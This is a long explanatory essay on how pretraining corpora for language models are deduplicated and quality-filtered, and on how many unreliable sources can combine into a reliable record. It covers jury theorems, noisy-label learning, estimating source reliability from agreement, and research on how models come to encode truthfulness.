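Open collections of training text have grown quickly. According to *Essential-Web v1.0* (2025), C4, a 2019 collection of filtered web pages, has 160 billion tokens. FineWeb-Edu, which keeps pages that look educational, has 1.3 trillion, and DCLM-baseline, which keeps pages that resemble good explanations, has 3.6 trillion. Essential-Web has 24 trillion tokens from 23.6 billion documents. Mathematics makes up less than 0.5% of Common Crawl, so developers who want a model to be good at mathematics usually add separate collections.

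*IMU-1* (2026) describes a typical recent training mixture for a small model: web pages, textbooks written by a language model, Python code, mathematics, PDF documents and Wikipedia. Such mixtures contain a far larger share of reference and teaching material than the web does.

Older collections relied more on people's recommendations to each other. OpenWebText, a copy of the corpus behind the early model GPT-2, contains pages that users of the forum Reddit had linked to and at least three others had voted for. *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?* (Gururangan, Card and colleagues, 2022) found that 1% of OpenWebText's 311,000 web domains supplied 75% of the documents, and that British and American news organisations were among the largest sources.

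Reputable news may now be harder to collect. Websites can publish a file that asks crawlers, the programs that gather web pages, to stay away. *Is Misinformation More Open?* (2025) found that 60.0% of reputable news sites ask at least one AI company's crawler to stay away, compared with 9.1% of misinformation sites. A developer who respects these requests will therefore lose more reputable news than misinformation, unless the publishers sell access.

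### How developers remove copies

To find exact copies, a program computes a short code, called a hash, from each document's text. Identical documents have identical hashes, so the program can keep one and delete the rest without comparing every pair.

Near copies, such as the same news report under two headlines, need another method. In a common one, called MinHash, the program works as follows:

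- It splits each document into overlapping runs of a few words.
- It applies a hash function to every run and keeps only the smallest result. It repeats this with, say, 100 different functions, which gives each document a list of 100 numbers.
- It divides the list into 20 groups of five. If two documents have the same five numbers in any group, it treats them as likely copies and usually keeps only one.

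The method works because the chance that two documents match on any given number equals J, the fraction of their runs that they have in common. The chance that they match in at least one group is then 1 − (1 − J⁵)²⁰, which is over 99.9% for documents with 80% of their runs in common and about 5% for documents with 30%.

Removing copies can improve accuracy when people copy errors more often than correct answers. In Li and colleagues' flight data, some sites shared the same data, and the two largest such groups were only 71% and 53% accurate. Keeping one site from each group raised the accuracy of the most common answer from 86.4% to 92.7%. If people mostly copied from reliable sources, removing copies would lower accuracy. Removing copies also doesn't affect a false claim that many people have put in their own words.

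### How a quality filter works

*Data Strategies for Large Language Models* (2026) distinguishes filters that follow fixed rules, such as a limit on the share of symbols in a page, from those that use a trained model to judge quality. A developer who trains such a model has to decide what counts as good text, usually by choosing examples.

Gururangan and colleagues rebuilt the filter for GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, from its published description. As examples of good text, they used 240 million words drawn equally from Wikipedia, books and OpenWebText, and as examples of bad text, the same amount of unselected Common Crawl. They trained a simple classifier to tell the two apart by the words and short phrases in each document, and it classified 91.7% of new documents correctly. The classifier gives each web page a probability of belonging with the good examples, and a developer can keep the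 pages that score highest.

The choice of good examples has since changed. DCLM-baseline's developers, like those of Olmo 3, trained a classifier with chatbot material and plain-language explanations as the good examples, then kept the top 10% of pages. *GneissWeb* (2025) combines that classifier with a second one, which its developers trained on 400,000 documents. Half of these were good examples, either machine-written text or pages that a language model had rated as highly educational.

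FineWeb-Edu's developers asked a large language model to score a sample of pages from 0 to 5 for educational value, then trained a much smaller model to predict those scores, because running the large one on billions of pages would cost too much. IMU-1's developers kept web pages that the smaller model scored above 2.75 in the first stage of training and above 3.2 in the second.

If someone changed "Canberra" to "Sydney" throughout a clear, well-organised page about Australian government, any of these filters would probably score it about the same.

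### Do the filters favour accurate text?

A filter could still favour accurate text indirectly, if writers who use the style it selects for also tend to be more careful about facts. Suppose half of all pages come from careful writers, who are right 95% of the time, and half from careless writers, who are right 75% of the time. The average is then 85%. If a filter keeps 30% of the careful writers' pages and 10% of the careless writers', the average rises to 90%. If it keeps the same share of both, the average stays at 85%.

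In the one direct comparison, Gururangan and colleagues applied their copy of the GPT-3 filter to about 17,600 articles from news outlets with different ratings for factual reporting, and the filter's scores did not correspond to the ratings. Subject and style affected the scores much more. Among opinion articles in American school newspapers, those about Donald Trump and the presidential election scored about 35 percentage points higher than those about food. Using "I", "we" or "you" lowered an article's score by about five points, and doubling its length raised it by about nine.

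That test is limited because news is a hard case for a filter based on style. Outlets that publish false stories often write in the same style as those that don't. The filter might do better at separating a medical school's page from an advertisement for a miracle cure.

In *Is a Document Educational or Just Wikipedia-Style?*, Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz (2026) tested three educational filters on 100,000 web documents, before and after a language model rewrote them in the style of Wikipedia. The model was told to keep the information the same. The average score rose from 1.19 to 1.49 on FineWeb-Edu's filter, and slightly more on the other two. Depending on the filter, about 5% to 7% of the documents failed a cut-off of 3 before the rewrite and passed it afterwards.

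The researchers also asked people to score 100 documents by the same criteria as the large language model whose scores are used to train such filters. On average, people scored the documents 0.77 points lower than the model did. The gap may be smaller for ordinary pages, because the researchers had picked the documents whose scores changed most after rewriting.

These results show that style alone can sometimes get a page into a corpus. They don't measure accuracy, because the rewriting was meant to leave the facts unchanged. A more direct test would keep the style and make the claims false.

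*Removing Noise, not Finding Gold* (2025) found that filters improve models mainly by discarding bad text, rather than by making the corpus resemble the good examples. If the discarded pages are mostly spam and advertising, the filter may also remove many false claims. It would be much less likely to remove a polished article that is wrong.

There appears to be no published audit in which people checked randomly chosen claims from a pretraining corpus against the facts. Essential-Web comes closest, because every document in it has a label for "technical correctness". But a small language model assigned the labels by imitating a larger one, and nobody checked the documents' claims individually. Such a model may detect a muddled proof but is unlikely to detect a wrong date of birth.

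The label has at least proved useful for choosing text. Essential-Web continued training a partly trained model on mathematical pages that were labelled as correct and contained reasoning. The model then solved 21.3% of a set of school mathematics problems, compared with 4.8% for a model that had continued with general web text. Most of that gain could have come from training on more mathematics, since Essential-Web didn't compare correct pages with incorrect ones on the same subject.

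## How can many unreliable writers add up to a reliable record?

A body of text can be a better guide to the facts than any of the people who wrote it. Suppose several people write about the same question, each is right more often than chance, and they make their mistakes independently. Their agreement is then evidence that they are right, and this evidence is stronger when each of them is more reliable.

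### What a margin is worth

Take a yes/no question whose two answers are equally likely beforehand. Each writer is right with probability q, whichever answer is true. A writer who asserts "yes" is then q/(1 − q) times as likely to do so if the answer is yes as if it is no. A writer who asserts "no" shifts the odds by the same factor in the other direction, so one "no" cancels one "yes". If the writers on one side outnumber the others by k, the odds that they are right are

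(q/(1 − q))ᵏ.

When q is 0.6, one writer gives odds of 1.5 to 1. A margin of five gives 7.6 to 1, a margin of ten gives 58 to 1, and a margin of 20 gives about 3,300 to 1. A margin of six such writers gives slightly higher odds than one writer who is right nine times in ten.

In *On the Significance of the Absolute Margin*, the philosopher Christian List credits the formula to the Marquis de Condorcet, an eighteenth-century French mathematician. The odds depend only on q and the margin, so they are the same for a vote of 20 to 0 as for a vote of 520 to 500.

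That seems odd, and it holds only for a reader who already knows q. The proportion of votes on each side is also evidence about q. Robert Goodin points out that if a large group of independent voters splits 60 to 40, their average reliability must be either 0.6 or 0.4. By the same reasoning, a split of 520 to 500 suggests that the writers are right about 51% of the time at best. If q is 0.51, a margin of 20 gives odds of only 2.2 to 1.

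### Condorcet's theorem

Condorcet also worked out how often a majority will be right. His 1785 theorem assumes that voters are equally reliable, that each is right more than half the time, and that whether one is right is independent of whether the others are. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) compares such voters to repeated tosses of a coin biased towards the truth. The more tosses there are, the more likely it is that most of them will be right.

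| Reliability of each writer | Majority of 11 | Majority of 101 | Majority of 1,001 | Majority of 10,001 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 25% | 2% | almost never | almost never |
| 0.51 | 53% | 58% | 74% | 98% |
| 0.6 | 75% | 98% | almost always | almost always |
| 0.75 | 97% | almost always | almost always | almost always |

A writer who is right 60% of the time is unreliable, but a majority of 101 such writers is right 98% of the time. If each writer is right only 51% of the time, reaching the same accuracy takes about a hundred times as many. If each is right less than half the time, adding writers makes the majority more likely to be wrong.

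Real writers aren't equally reliable, and adding bad ones to a small group of good ones can make the majority less likely to be right. A reader who knew which writers were more reliable could give them more weight.

### Winning with a fifth of the vote

Most questions have more than two possible answers. *Epistemic democracy* (2001) generalises Condorcet's theorem to plurality voting, in which the most popular answer wins even if most people chose something else. In a large enough group of independent writers, the right answer will win if each writer is more likely to give it than any particular wrong answer.

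In the earlier example of who invented plastic, 20% of the sentences give the right name, and each of 80 wrong names appears in 1%. In fifty such sentences, the right name would appear about ten times, and the most common wrong name probably two or three times.

Even a few matching sentences are strong evidence here. A reader who sees one sentence should give the name in it a 20% chance of being right. But a sentence is 20 times as likely to contain a particular name if that name is right as if it is wrong. If two independent sentences agree, the odds in favour of their name are 400 to 1 against any one rival and 5 to 1 against all 80 rivals together, so the name has an 83% chance of being right. If three agree, the chance rises to 99%. If three independent writers agreed on a yes/no question, and each was right 60% of the time, their answer would have only a 77% chance of being right.

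Independent errors are unlikely to coincide when a question has many possible wrong answers. A group of writers who are usually wrong about such a question can therefore identify the right answer more quickly than a group who are usually right about a yes/no question.

### Reproducing the errors or removing them

A base model trained on those sentences would be wrong four times in five if it gave each name as often as it appears in them, but right every time if it always gave the most likely name. Developers can choose either extreme, or something in between, with a setting called temperature. The program that picks the name raises each of the model's probabilities to the power 1/T, where T is the temperature, and then rescales the results so that they add up to 1.

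At a temperature of 1, the probabilities don't change, so the model gives each name as often as it appears in the text. It gives the right name 83% of the time at a temperature of ½ and 99% of the time at ⅓, the same figures as for two and three matching sentences. Sampling at a temperature of ½ is equivalent to drawing pairs of names at a temperature of 1 until the two names in a pair match. As the temperature approaches zero, the probability that the model chooses the most likely name approaches 100%.

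*Transcendence* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) proved that frequency matching can't make a model more accurate than its best source if every source is equally likely to answer each question. The model's answers are a blend of the sources' answers, so its score is the average of their scores. If three people are right 60%, 65% and 70% of the time, the model is right 65% of the time. If their errors are independent and the question is yes/no, choosing the answer most people gave is right 72% of the time, slightly more often than the best of the three.

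Always choosing the most likely answer makes a model less accurate when the most common answer in its training text is wrong. In the earlier example of the film that credited the wrong chemist, a model that matches the frequencies in the text gives the right name one time in five, while a model that always chooses the most likely name never gives it.

### Chess players and invented facts

Zhang and colleagues tested their theory on chess, where ratings measure how well people play. They trained three models on games from the website Lichess, written out as lists of moves. The first model's games came from players rated up to 1000, the second's from players up to 1300 and the third's from players up to 1500. The models were trained only to predict how each game's text continued, without being given the rules or the players' ratings.

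The models trained on players rated up to 1000 and 1300 both reached a rating of around 1500 at a temperature of 0.001. They outperformed the players they were trained on only at low temperatures, as the theory predicted. When the temperature was lowered from 1 to 0.001, the first model chose the move that the chess program Stockfish ranked best 29.6% of the time, up from 22.6%. Most of the benefit came from a few positions. Weak players often play reasonably until they blunder at a critical moment, and if different players blunder in different ways, the most likely move avoids most blunders.

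The third model didn't surpass the players it learned from. Zhang and colleagues found less variety in the stronger players' moves and suggested this as the reason. A player rated 1000 may play like one rated 1500 who makes random slips, but the errors of a player rated 1500 aren't all random slips. Many players at that level may fail to understand the same positions, and combining their moves wouldn't correct the errors they share.

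*CHSM8* (2026) reports a match between a newer model, also trained only by prediction, and the 2024 model that had learned from players rated up to 1500. The newer model won 163 games, drew 30 and lost seven. A large gap was expected because the older model had learned only from weaker players, but a match between two different models can't show how much of the gap came from their training games.

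*A Taxonomy of Transcendence* (Abreu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), a direct follow-up, moved from chess to statements of fact. The researchers kept the structure of a database of real facts but replaced the names with invented ones, so that a model could not have seen the facts before. They simulated up to 100 experts. In one version, each expert had a 20% chance of holding the right belief about any fact, and otherwise held a random false belief of the same type, such as the wrong country. A program turned the experts' beliefs into ten million paragraphs, and the researchers trained the small language model GPT-2 on them.

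With 100 experts, the model answered over 80% of questions correctly when it always gave its most likely answer. At a temperature of 1, its accuracy stayed close to that of the experts. The example of the 81 names predicts this pattern. It depends on the experts making independent errors, which the simulation guaranteed. Abreu and colleagues acknowledge that real people who know little about a subject often share the same misconceptions.

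They also tested whether a model could answer questions that no single expert could. For example, one writer may know who composed an opera and another where that composer was born, so neither can say where the opera's composer was born. The experts in this test made no mistakes. A larger model, with a billion adjustable numbers, answered 34% of such questions correctly, compared with 20% for a simple method based on which names occur together. When the model first wrote out the intermediate fact, such as the composer's name, it answered over 60% correctly. Combining facts is a separate way for a collection of texts to provide more than any one writer could, because voting can't produce an answer that nobody gave.

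### Learning one rule from many different cases

Writers may give only one or two answers to a question, which is too few for a majority vote. In chess, for example, nearly every position after about the fifteenth move occurs only once in the training games. A model can still combine evidence from different cases if one rule covers them, as the rules of multiplication cover even problems that nobody has written down.

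Angluin and Laird (1988), in *Learning From Noisy Examples*, studied how many examples a learner needs to find a rule when some of the examples are wrong. They imagine a new customs official who wants a rule for recognising smugglers. Inspectors search each traveller and record whether he is a smuggler, but they sometimes miss hidden goods, or blame an innocent traveller for goods that someone else put in his bag. Each record is wrong with the same probability e, independently of the others, and e is below one half.

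If every record were right, the official could reject any rule that conflicted with even one of them. With wrong records, the correct rule itself will conflict with some, so Angluin and Laird have the official choose the rule with the fewest conflicts. The correct rule conflicts with a share e of the records. A rule that misjudges a share d of travellers conflicts with a share

d(1 − e) + (1 − d)e = e + d(1 − 2e).

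The first term covers travellers whom the rule misjudges and the inspectors record correctly. The second covers travellers whom the rule judges correctly and the inspectors don't record correctly.

The bad rule therefore conflicts with more records than the correct rule does, by d(1 − 2e). Suppose 40% of the records are wrong and a rule misjudges one traveller in five. It will conflict with 44% of the records in the long run, compared with 40% for the correct rule. A few dozen records can't reliably reveal such a small difference, but several thousand can. Random variation in a percentage shrinks only with the square root of the number of records, so halving the gap makes it necessary to collect four times as many. The number needed therefore grows in proportion to

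1/(1 − 2e)².

This factor is 4 when a quarter of the records are wrong, 25 when 40% are wrong and 2,500 when 49% are wrong. For the same reason, Condorcet's crowd has to be a hundred times larger when its members are right 51% of the time instead of 60%. When exactly half the records are wrong, they contain no information about who is a smuggler, so collecting more of them doesn't help.

The official doesn't need to know the error rate in advance. Angluin and Laird show that he can estimate it from the records, because the rule with the fewest conflicts will conflict with about a share e of them. In some cases, however, searching all the candidates for that rule would take impractically long, even though the records contain enough information to pick out the right one.

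Random errors are also easier to overcome than other kinds. Angluin and Laird cite a proof that if an adversary chooses the errors, no method can guarantee a rule with an error rate below the share of records the adversary controls. Errors that are more common in some cases than others can also mislead a learner that picks the rule conflicting with the fewest records. Suppose all travellers in a group are smugglers, and inspectors wrongly clear 60% of those with false-bottomed suitcases and 48% of the rest. If one in ten has such a suitcase, fewer than half the records are wrong. But the correct rule, that everyone is a smuggler, conflicts with 49.2% of the records, while a rule that exempts people with false-bottomed suitcases conflicts with only 47.2%.

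Kearns (1998) writes in *Efficient Noise-Tolerant Learning From Statistical Queries* that Angluin and Laird's model of random errors became common in experiments as well as theory.

### Training on mostly wrong labels

Language models are neural networks, which can learn despite many random errors in their training data. In *Deep Learning is Robust to Massive Label Noise*, Rolnick, Veit and colleagues (2017) trained networks to recognise handwritten digits. For every image with a correct label, they added 100 with labels chosen at random. About 11 in every 101 labels were then correct, compared with about ten if all had been random. The best network still recognised 91% of new digits, though the simplest recognised only about 40%.

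Networks tolerated less noise on harder tasks. A network trained with ten random labels for each correct one sorted over 85% of small photographs correctly into ten categories. On ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs, a network trained with five random labels for each correct one included the right category among its five best guesses more than 70% of the time.

The researchers explain that random labels pull a network's internal numbers in different directions and largely cancel out, while the correct labels pull the same way. Learning from such labels takes a lot of data. A network needed about 2,000 correct labels to recognise 90% of the digits when there were ten random labels for each correct one, and about 10,000 when there were fifty. The total number of labels, including the random ones, rose from 22,000 to 510,000, or about 23 times. We would expect about 21 times from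 Angluin and Laird's square law, since the share of deliberately correct labels fell from one in 11 to one in 51.

Rolnick and colleagues also tried errors that favoured particular wrong answers, such as a digit that looks like the right one. The networks did almost as well, as long as the right label was still the most common by at least a small margin. In another test, mislabelled pictures of unrelated objects did about half as much harm as mislabelled pictures from the task itself, and mislabelled random dots did almost none. If the same is true of text, pages of nonsense would do less harm to a model's knowledge of chemistry than pages of wrong chemistry.

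### The cost of shared errors

Writers can make the same mistake without copying one another or even communicating. Two reporters who rely on the same faulty press release will both be wrong. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls such influences common causes. They include shared evidence, concepts and methods, and when one person is wrong, they usually make others more likely to be wrong too.

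To measure the cost, count a right answer as 1 and a wrong one as 0, and take the average over n writers. If they are independent, the variance of this average is v/n, where v is the variance of a single answer. If the correctness of every pair of writers has a correlation of r, the variance rises to

v(1 + (n − 1)r)/n.

By this measure, n writers are worth only as many independent ones as

n/(1 + (n − 1)r).

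| Correlation r | 100 writers are worth | 10,000 writers are worth |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 10,000 |
| 0.01 | 50 | 99 |
| 0.1 | 9.2 | 10 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 2 |

A correlation of 0.1 between writers would be hard to notice. If each writer is right 60% of the time, learning that one is right raises the chance that another is right to only 64%. Yet with this correlation, 100 writers provide only about as much evidence as nine independent ones. However many more people write, the equivalent number of independent writers can't exceed 1 divided by the correlation, which is ten here.

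The formula can also understate the damage, because how often a majority is right depends on how the errors are connected. Suppose 100 writers are each right 60% of the time on yes/no questions, and each has a one-in-three chance of copying a well-known website on any question. The website is also right 60% of the time. The correlation between any two writers is then 1/9, and the formula treats the group as equivalent to 8.3 independent writers, whose majority would be right a little over 70% of the time. But the group's majority is right only about 61% of the time, because when the website is wrong, the writers who copy it and those who make their own mistakes together nearly always outnumber those who are right.

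If someone could identify and remove the copies, about 67 independent writers would remain, and their majority would be right about 95% of the time. The flight websites in the earlier audit show the same problem in real data. A majority of five independent sites of average quality would be right 94% of the time, but the most common answer among all 38 was right only 86.4% of the time.

Removing copies doesn't help when the evidence itself is misleading. Suppose the available evidence is good on nine questions in ten, and each writer who studies it is right 70% of the time on those questions. On the tenth, the evidence is misleading, and each writer is right only 30% of the time. A single writer is right 66% of the time overall. As more people study the evidence and write down their own conclusions, the majority becomes almost certain to be right on the first nine questions and almost certain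 to be wrong on the tenth. Its accuracy approaches 90%, and adding writers can't raise it further unless someone finds better evidence.

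## How can a model learn which sources to believe without being told?

A reader who knows how reliable each writer is can give more weight to the more reliable ones. Nobody gives a language model this information, but text contains evidence about it, because writers who are usually right about a subject tend to agree with each other.

### Working out reliability from agreement

Suppose Anna, Ben and Clara each write a guide to the same 10,000 mountain springs, stating whether the water in each spring is safe to drink. Half the springs are safe. The writers make their mistakes independently, and each is wrong as often about safe springs as about unsafe ones. A reader has the three guides but has never tested any of the water.

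The reader can still count how often the guides agree. Anna and Ben agree on 66% of the springs, Anna and Clara on 58%, and Ben and Clara on 54%.

Two writers agree when both are right or both are wrong. If their reliabilities are q₁ and q₂, the probability that they agree is

a = q₁q₂ + (1 − q₁)(1 − q₂).

The formula is simpler on another scale, c = 2q − 1. A writer who is always right has a c of 1, one who does no better than a coin has a c of 0, and one who is always wrong has a c of −1. On this scale,

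2a − 1 = c₁c₂.

Writing A, B and C for the three writers' values of c, the reader's counts give

AB = 0.32, AC = 0.16, BC = 0.08.

Multiplying AB by AC and dividing by BC leaves A², which is 0.64. So A is 0.8, which makes B 0.4 and C 0.2. Converting these back to percentages, the reader learns without an answer key that Anna is right 90% of the time, Ben 70% and Clara 60%.

The reader can use these figures to make better decisions. A majority vote among the three guides would be right for 83% of the springs. But when Anna disagrees with both of the others, the odds are about 2.6 to 1 that she is right, so the reader should always follow her and be right for 90% of the springs.

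The method needs a lot of data when some sources are weak. With 10,000 springs, the estimate of Anna's reliability is typically off by about two percentage points. With only 100, about one time in four Ben and Clara would agree on half the springs or fewer, and the formula would then give no sensible answer.

### The mirror-image solution

A could also be −0.8, because its square is also 0.64. In that case B is −0.4 and C is −0.2, so Anna is right 10% of the time, Ben 30% and Clara 40%. The guides would agree as often as before, but most of the springs Anna calls safe would make people ill.

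More guides wouldn't show whether the writers are mostly right or mostly wrong, because agreement rates stay the same if every right answer becomes wrong and every wrong answer becomes right. The reader has to assume that the writers are mostly better than chance, or check a few answers some other way. If the reader tests ten springs and Anna is right about nine of them, the odds are 43 million to 1 that she is right 90% of the time rather than 10%.

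The philosophical arguments about shared language support the assumption that writers do better than chance on everyday matters, but they can do worse than chance on a particular subject if most of them share a misconception about it. A method based on agreement would then rate the few who are right as the least reliable.

A reader can also check some claims without counting how many sources agree. Someone who knows arithmetic can tell which of two writers gets sums right, and someone who finds a weather forecast and the next day's weather records can compare them.

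The calculation also requires that Anna, Ben and Clara make their errors independently. Suppose Ben has copied Clara's guide, so that both are right 60% of the time and always agree. The same formula then gives an accuracy of 100% for Ben and Clara but only 58% for Anna, who is still right 90% of the time.

With three guides, the reader can't detect the copying, because working out the three reliabilities uses all three agreement rates. A fourth guide makes a test possible. If D is the fourth writer's value of c, then AB × CD should equal AC × BD, and both should equal AD × BC. Large differences between these products would suggest that some of the guides share their errors.

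### From doctors to websites

Philip Dawid and Allan Skene published a general method for this kind of problem in 1979. They were interested in doctors who give different assessments of the same patients when nobody knows the correct assessment. Their method allows more than two answers, and it allows a doctor to make some kinds of mistake more often than others. In its simplest form, it works as follows:

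- Take the most common answer to each question as a provisional answer.
- Estimate each source's reliability from how often it matches the provisional answers.
- Work out the probability of each answer again, giving more weight to the more reliable sources.
- Repeat the last two steps until the estimates stop changing.

For the guides to the springs, the first round estimates that Anna is right 85% of the time, Ben 81% and Clara 73%. These estimates are already in the right order but too close together, because each writer's own vote helped decide the provisional answers. Further rounds move them slowly towards 90%, 70% and 60%. The method assumes that sources are mostly right, because it starts from the most common answers.

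Computer scientists later developed similar methods, called truth-discovery algorithms, to deal with websites that contradict each other. Google's researchers used one to score 5.6 million websites. It assumes by default that every site is 80% accurate, which also rules out the mirror-image solution.

### Why prediction rewards judging sources

A language model can learn to carry out these steps without developers programming it to, because estimating how reliable a page is helps it predict the page's next claims and so reduces its penalty. The page's reliability is then a latent variable, a quantity that never appears in the text but that the model can infer.

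Suppose half of all pages come from careful writers, who are right about yes/no questions 95% of the time, and half from careless writers, who are right 50% of the time. A model that knows nothing else about a page should give the page's first answer a 72.5% chance of being right. If the first five answers are all right, the chance that the sixth is right rises to 93%. If two of the five are wrong, it falls to 53%.

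To learn which sources to believe, the model needs some idea of the right answers, which it might get from how often each answer appears in the rest of the corpus. This would resemble Dawid and Skene's method, which estimates answers from many sources and judges each source by those answers.

### Truthful and untruthful personas

*Personas as a way to Model Truthfulness in Language Models* (Joshi, Rando and colleagues, 2023) gives an early account of how a model might learn which sources to believe. It suggests that models group writers by shared features, such as a formal style or agreement on certain facts, and it calls such a group a persona. No single writer covers every subject, so a model that could only judge writers one at a time would learn little about a doctor's reliability from a historian's. If the BBC and the New York Times belong to the same persona, what a model learns about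 the accuracy of one also affects its predictions about the other.

They tested this on Alpaca, a model trained to follow instructions, using questions that many people get wrong because of popular misconceptions. They recorded the model's internal numbers while it processed each question, then trained a simple classifier to predict from those numbers whether the answer would be true. The classifier did best once the model had processed the whole question, scoring about 65% on a measure that combines missed cases and false alarms, which was better than guessing.

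This shows that the question alone contains some information about whether the model will answer truthfully, but not that the model has identified a kind of writer. Joshi and colleagues accept that the classifier may be detecting the style of the question, or the false assumptions that some questions contain.

In another experiment, they trained Alpaca further on true answers to 80% of the questions and tested it on the rest. They also trained one version on false answers and two on ordinary question sets that don't target misconceptions.

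| Further training | True answers, judged by a language model | True answers, judged by people |
|---|---|---|
| None | 39% | 32% |
| True answers | 74% | 58% |
| False answers | 10% | 7% |
| Ordinary questions (TriviaQA) | 24% | 15% |
| Ordinary questions (MS MARCO) | 38% | 21% |

The model can't have learned the new answers from the training questions, because those questions were about unrelated facts. For example, knowing that blood type doesn't affect personality doesn't help anyone judge whether one day's weather reflects the climate. Joshi and colleagues conclude that the training made the model answer as a truthful writer would. Training on about 160 questions produced nearly the full effect, which fits the idea that a model can learn which group of writers to follow from a few checked answers.

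Part of the gain could come from the model learning to reject whatever a question assumes, since "no" is often the correct answer in this set. On a separate set of misconceptions, training on true answers raised the score only from 54% to 59%, well within the margin of error, while training on false answers lowered it to 31%.

### Sources that disagree about arithmetic

To control what the sources wrote, Joshi and colleagues also trained small models from scratch on invented arithmetic. Each line of the training text gave a source's name and then an equation. Every operator had two possible meanings, such as addition and subtraction, and the researchers chose at random which one to call true.

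In one version of the text, two sources used the true meaning of every operator at least 80% of the time, and two others used it at most 20% of the time. In another version, each source was truthful about different operators, so no group of sources was truthful overall. The researchers trained classifiers to predict from a model's internal numbers whether the model would give the true result. The classifiers did better on operators they hadn't seen when the text contained a truthful group.

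They also left some sources' equations for one operator out of the training text, to test which meaning the model would predict for those sources. When the text contained a truthful group, the model predicted that a source that was truthful about three operators would be truthful about the fourth. Without such a group, it predicted that the same source would use the false meaning, because the most similar source in the training text did so.

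A name at the start of a line can therefore work as a label for reliability, even though nobody has told the model which names to trust. But the mirror-image problem remains, because with two mostly truthful sources and two mostly untruthful ones, swapping "true" and "false" would leave the pattern unchanged. The model can learn from these equations which sources belong together, but not which pair is mostly truthful.

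The models also seemed to compute both the true and the false result before choosing one. For the most truthful source, a classifier could read the true result from the model's internal numbers 100% of the time and the false result 79% of the time, compared with only 46% and 24% for an unrelated operation. If large models do the same, a little further training could change which answer they give without teaching them any new facts.

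The experiment makes the task easier than it is on the web, where many pages don't name a reliable source and a model has to infer one from the text. It also makes true and false answers equally easy to calculate, while in real text one may be much simpler than the other.

### A model that learns to detect false statements

In the persona account, a model may recognise truthful writers by how they write. *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues, 2025) suggests that a model could learn to separate true statements from false ones without clues from style, if true statements tend to appear near other true statements and false ones near other false ones.

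Each training example has only four tokens: a subject, its attribute, another subject and that subject's attribute. An example might pair "the capital of France" with "Paris" and "Churchill's nationality" with "British". Both attributes are right in a share ρ of the examples and chosen at random in the rest. "Right" means the attribute that most often follows the subject in the training text, so the experiment is strictly about the usual answer rather than the true one.

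If the number of possible attributes, m, is very large, a random attribute is almost never right by accident. The first pair of tokens then reveals whether the last token will be right or random. Suppose a model has memorised the right attributes and uses this clue. Its penalty for the last token is

- 0 in the true examples, because it can be certain of the attribute;
- log₂ m in the random ones, because any attribute is possible.

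A model that has memorised the same attributes but ignores the clue has to allow for both possibilities every time. It gives the right attribute a probability of about ρ and divides the remaining 1 − ρ among all the attributes. Its penalty is

- −log₂ ρ in the true examples;
- log₂ m − log₂(1 − ρ) in the random ones.

Averaged over all examples, the difference between the two models is

−ρ log₂ ρ − (1 − ρ) log₂(1 − ρ),

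which is the binary entropy of ρ. The clue saves one bit per example when half the examples are true, 0.47 bits when 90% are true, and 0.08 bits when 99% are true. It saves nothing when every example is true, because there is then nothing to find out.

Ravfogel and colleagues trained a very small model on examples of which 99% were true. It memorised the right attributes within about 1,000 training steps. At that stage, it also confidently predicted the right attribute in the false examples, which was a mistake because the text there gave a wrong one.

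After about 7,500 steps, or a million examples, a simple weighted sum of the model's internal numbers could suddenly separate true examples from false ones. This is called a linear truth code. At about the same time, the model became less confident of the right attribute when it followed a false statement. It makes sense that these changes came after the model had learned the facts, because it can't recognise a statement as unusual before it has learned the usual answer.

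The researchers also worked out how a simplified version of the model does this:

- When the model processes a subject, such as "the capital of France", its stored associations supply "Paris".
- The model subtracts the attribute in the text from the stored one. If the text also gives "Paris", the two largely cancel out. If it gives "Rome", numbers for both cities remain.
- A standard operation called normalisation rescales the model's internal numbers to a fixed overall size. After a match, few other numbers remain, so rescaling strengthens the prediction for the next attribute. After a mismatch, the leftover numbers take up some of the fixed size and the prediction is weaker.

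Small models trained on simple English sentences developed in the same way when the researchers paired true sentences with true ones and false sentences with false ones. But each model learned about only one kind of fact, such as where people work, so these results don't show that a model would use one code for every subject.

### The same pattern in larger models

Real corpora don't come in matched pairs, so Ravfogel and colleagues also tested Llama-3-8B, which Meta trained on ordinary text. The model was given sentences about which language someone speaks, then had to complete another of the same kind. The probability it gave to the right answer was 4.55 times as high after two true sentences as after two false ones.

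The hypothesis predicts this behaviour. When the researchers shifted the model's internal numbers in the direction that separates true sentences from false ones, the probability of the right answer tended to rise again, even after false sentences. But every sentence was about the languages people speak, so the model might have recognised that the languages on the page didn't match the names, without using any general idea of reliability.

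The researchers also tracked how Pythia-6.9B changed during training, using copies that its developers had published from different stages. Each test had four statements, and the first three were either all true or all false.

| Training step | Right answers to the last statement | Extra uncertainty after false statements | How well a classifier detected false statements (0.5 is guessing) |
|---|---|---|---|
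| 1,000 | 0.6% | 0.005 | 0.47 |
| 3,000 | 24% | 0.22 | 0.59 |
| 20,000 | 66% | 0.36 | 0.75 |
| 80,000 | 82% | 0.42 | 0.80 |
| 143,000 | 88% | 0.52 | 0.83 |

In Pythia, memorising facts and learning to detect false statements overlapped in time much more than in the small model, perhaps because a large model keeps encountering new facts throughout training. Pythia's extra uncertainty after false statements kept growing after memorisation had slowed. The researchers found no evidence that normalisation produces the truth code in Pythia. The small model therefore shows one way such a code can arise, but it may arise differently in large models.

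### Do false statements cluster in real text?

The explanation works for ordinary corpora only if false statements tend to appear together in them. Ravfogel and colleagues concluded that false assertions do cluster in the same articles, based on a collection of texts in which people had labelled each mention of an event by whether it happened. They kept 71,274 mentions with a definite label, of which 2.09% were "certain-false". If these were spread at random, two mentions from the same article would both have that label 0.044% of the time. The actual figure was 0.09%, about twice as high.

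The labels don't support that conclusion. Li, Peng and colleagues (2024) created them in *MAVEN-FACT* and used this one for events that, according to the text, certainly did not or will not happen. They told the annotators to judge only from the text and ignore anything else they knew. In one of their examples, a train driver applied the brakes "but was unable to stop in time". The event "stop" gets the label because the train didn't stop, even though the sentence may be accurate.

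The figures therefore show that denials cluster. An article about a failed rescue will say that several things didn't happen, and all of those statements can be true. A text full of lies could contain no denials if it described all its invented events as real.

Even the clustering of denials may partly come from the labelling. Annotators had a rule that if an event certainly didn't happen, any event labelled as a precondition for it should get the same label. This rule could add several such labels to one article.

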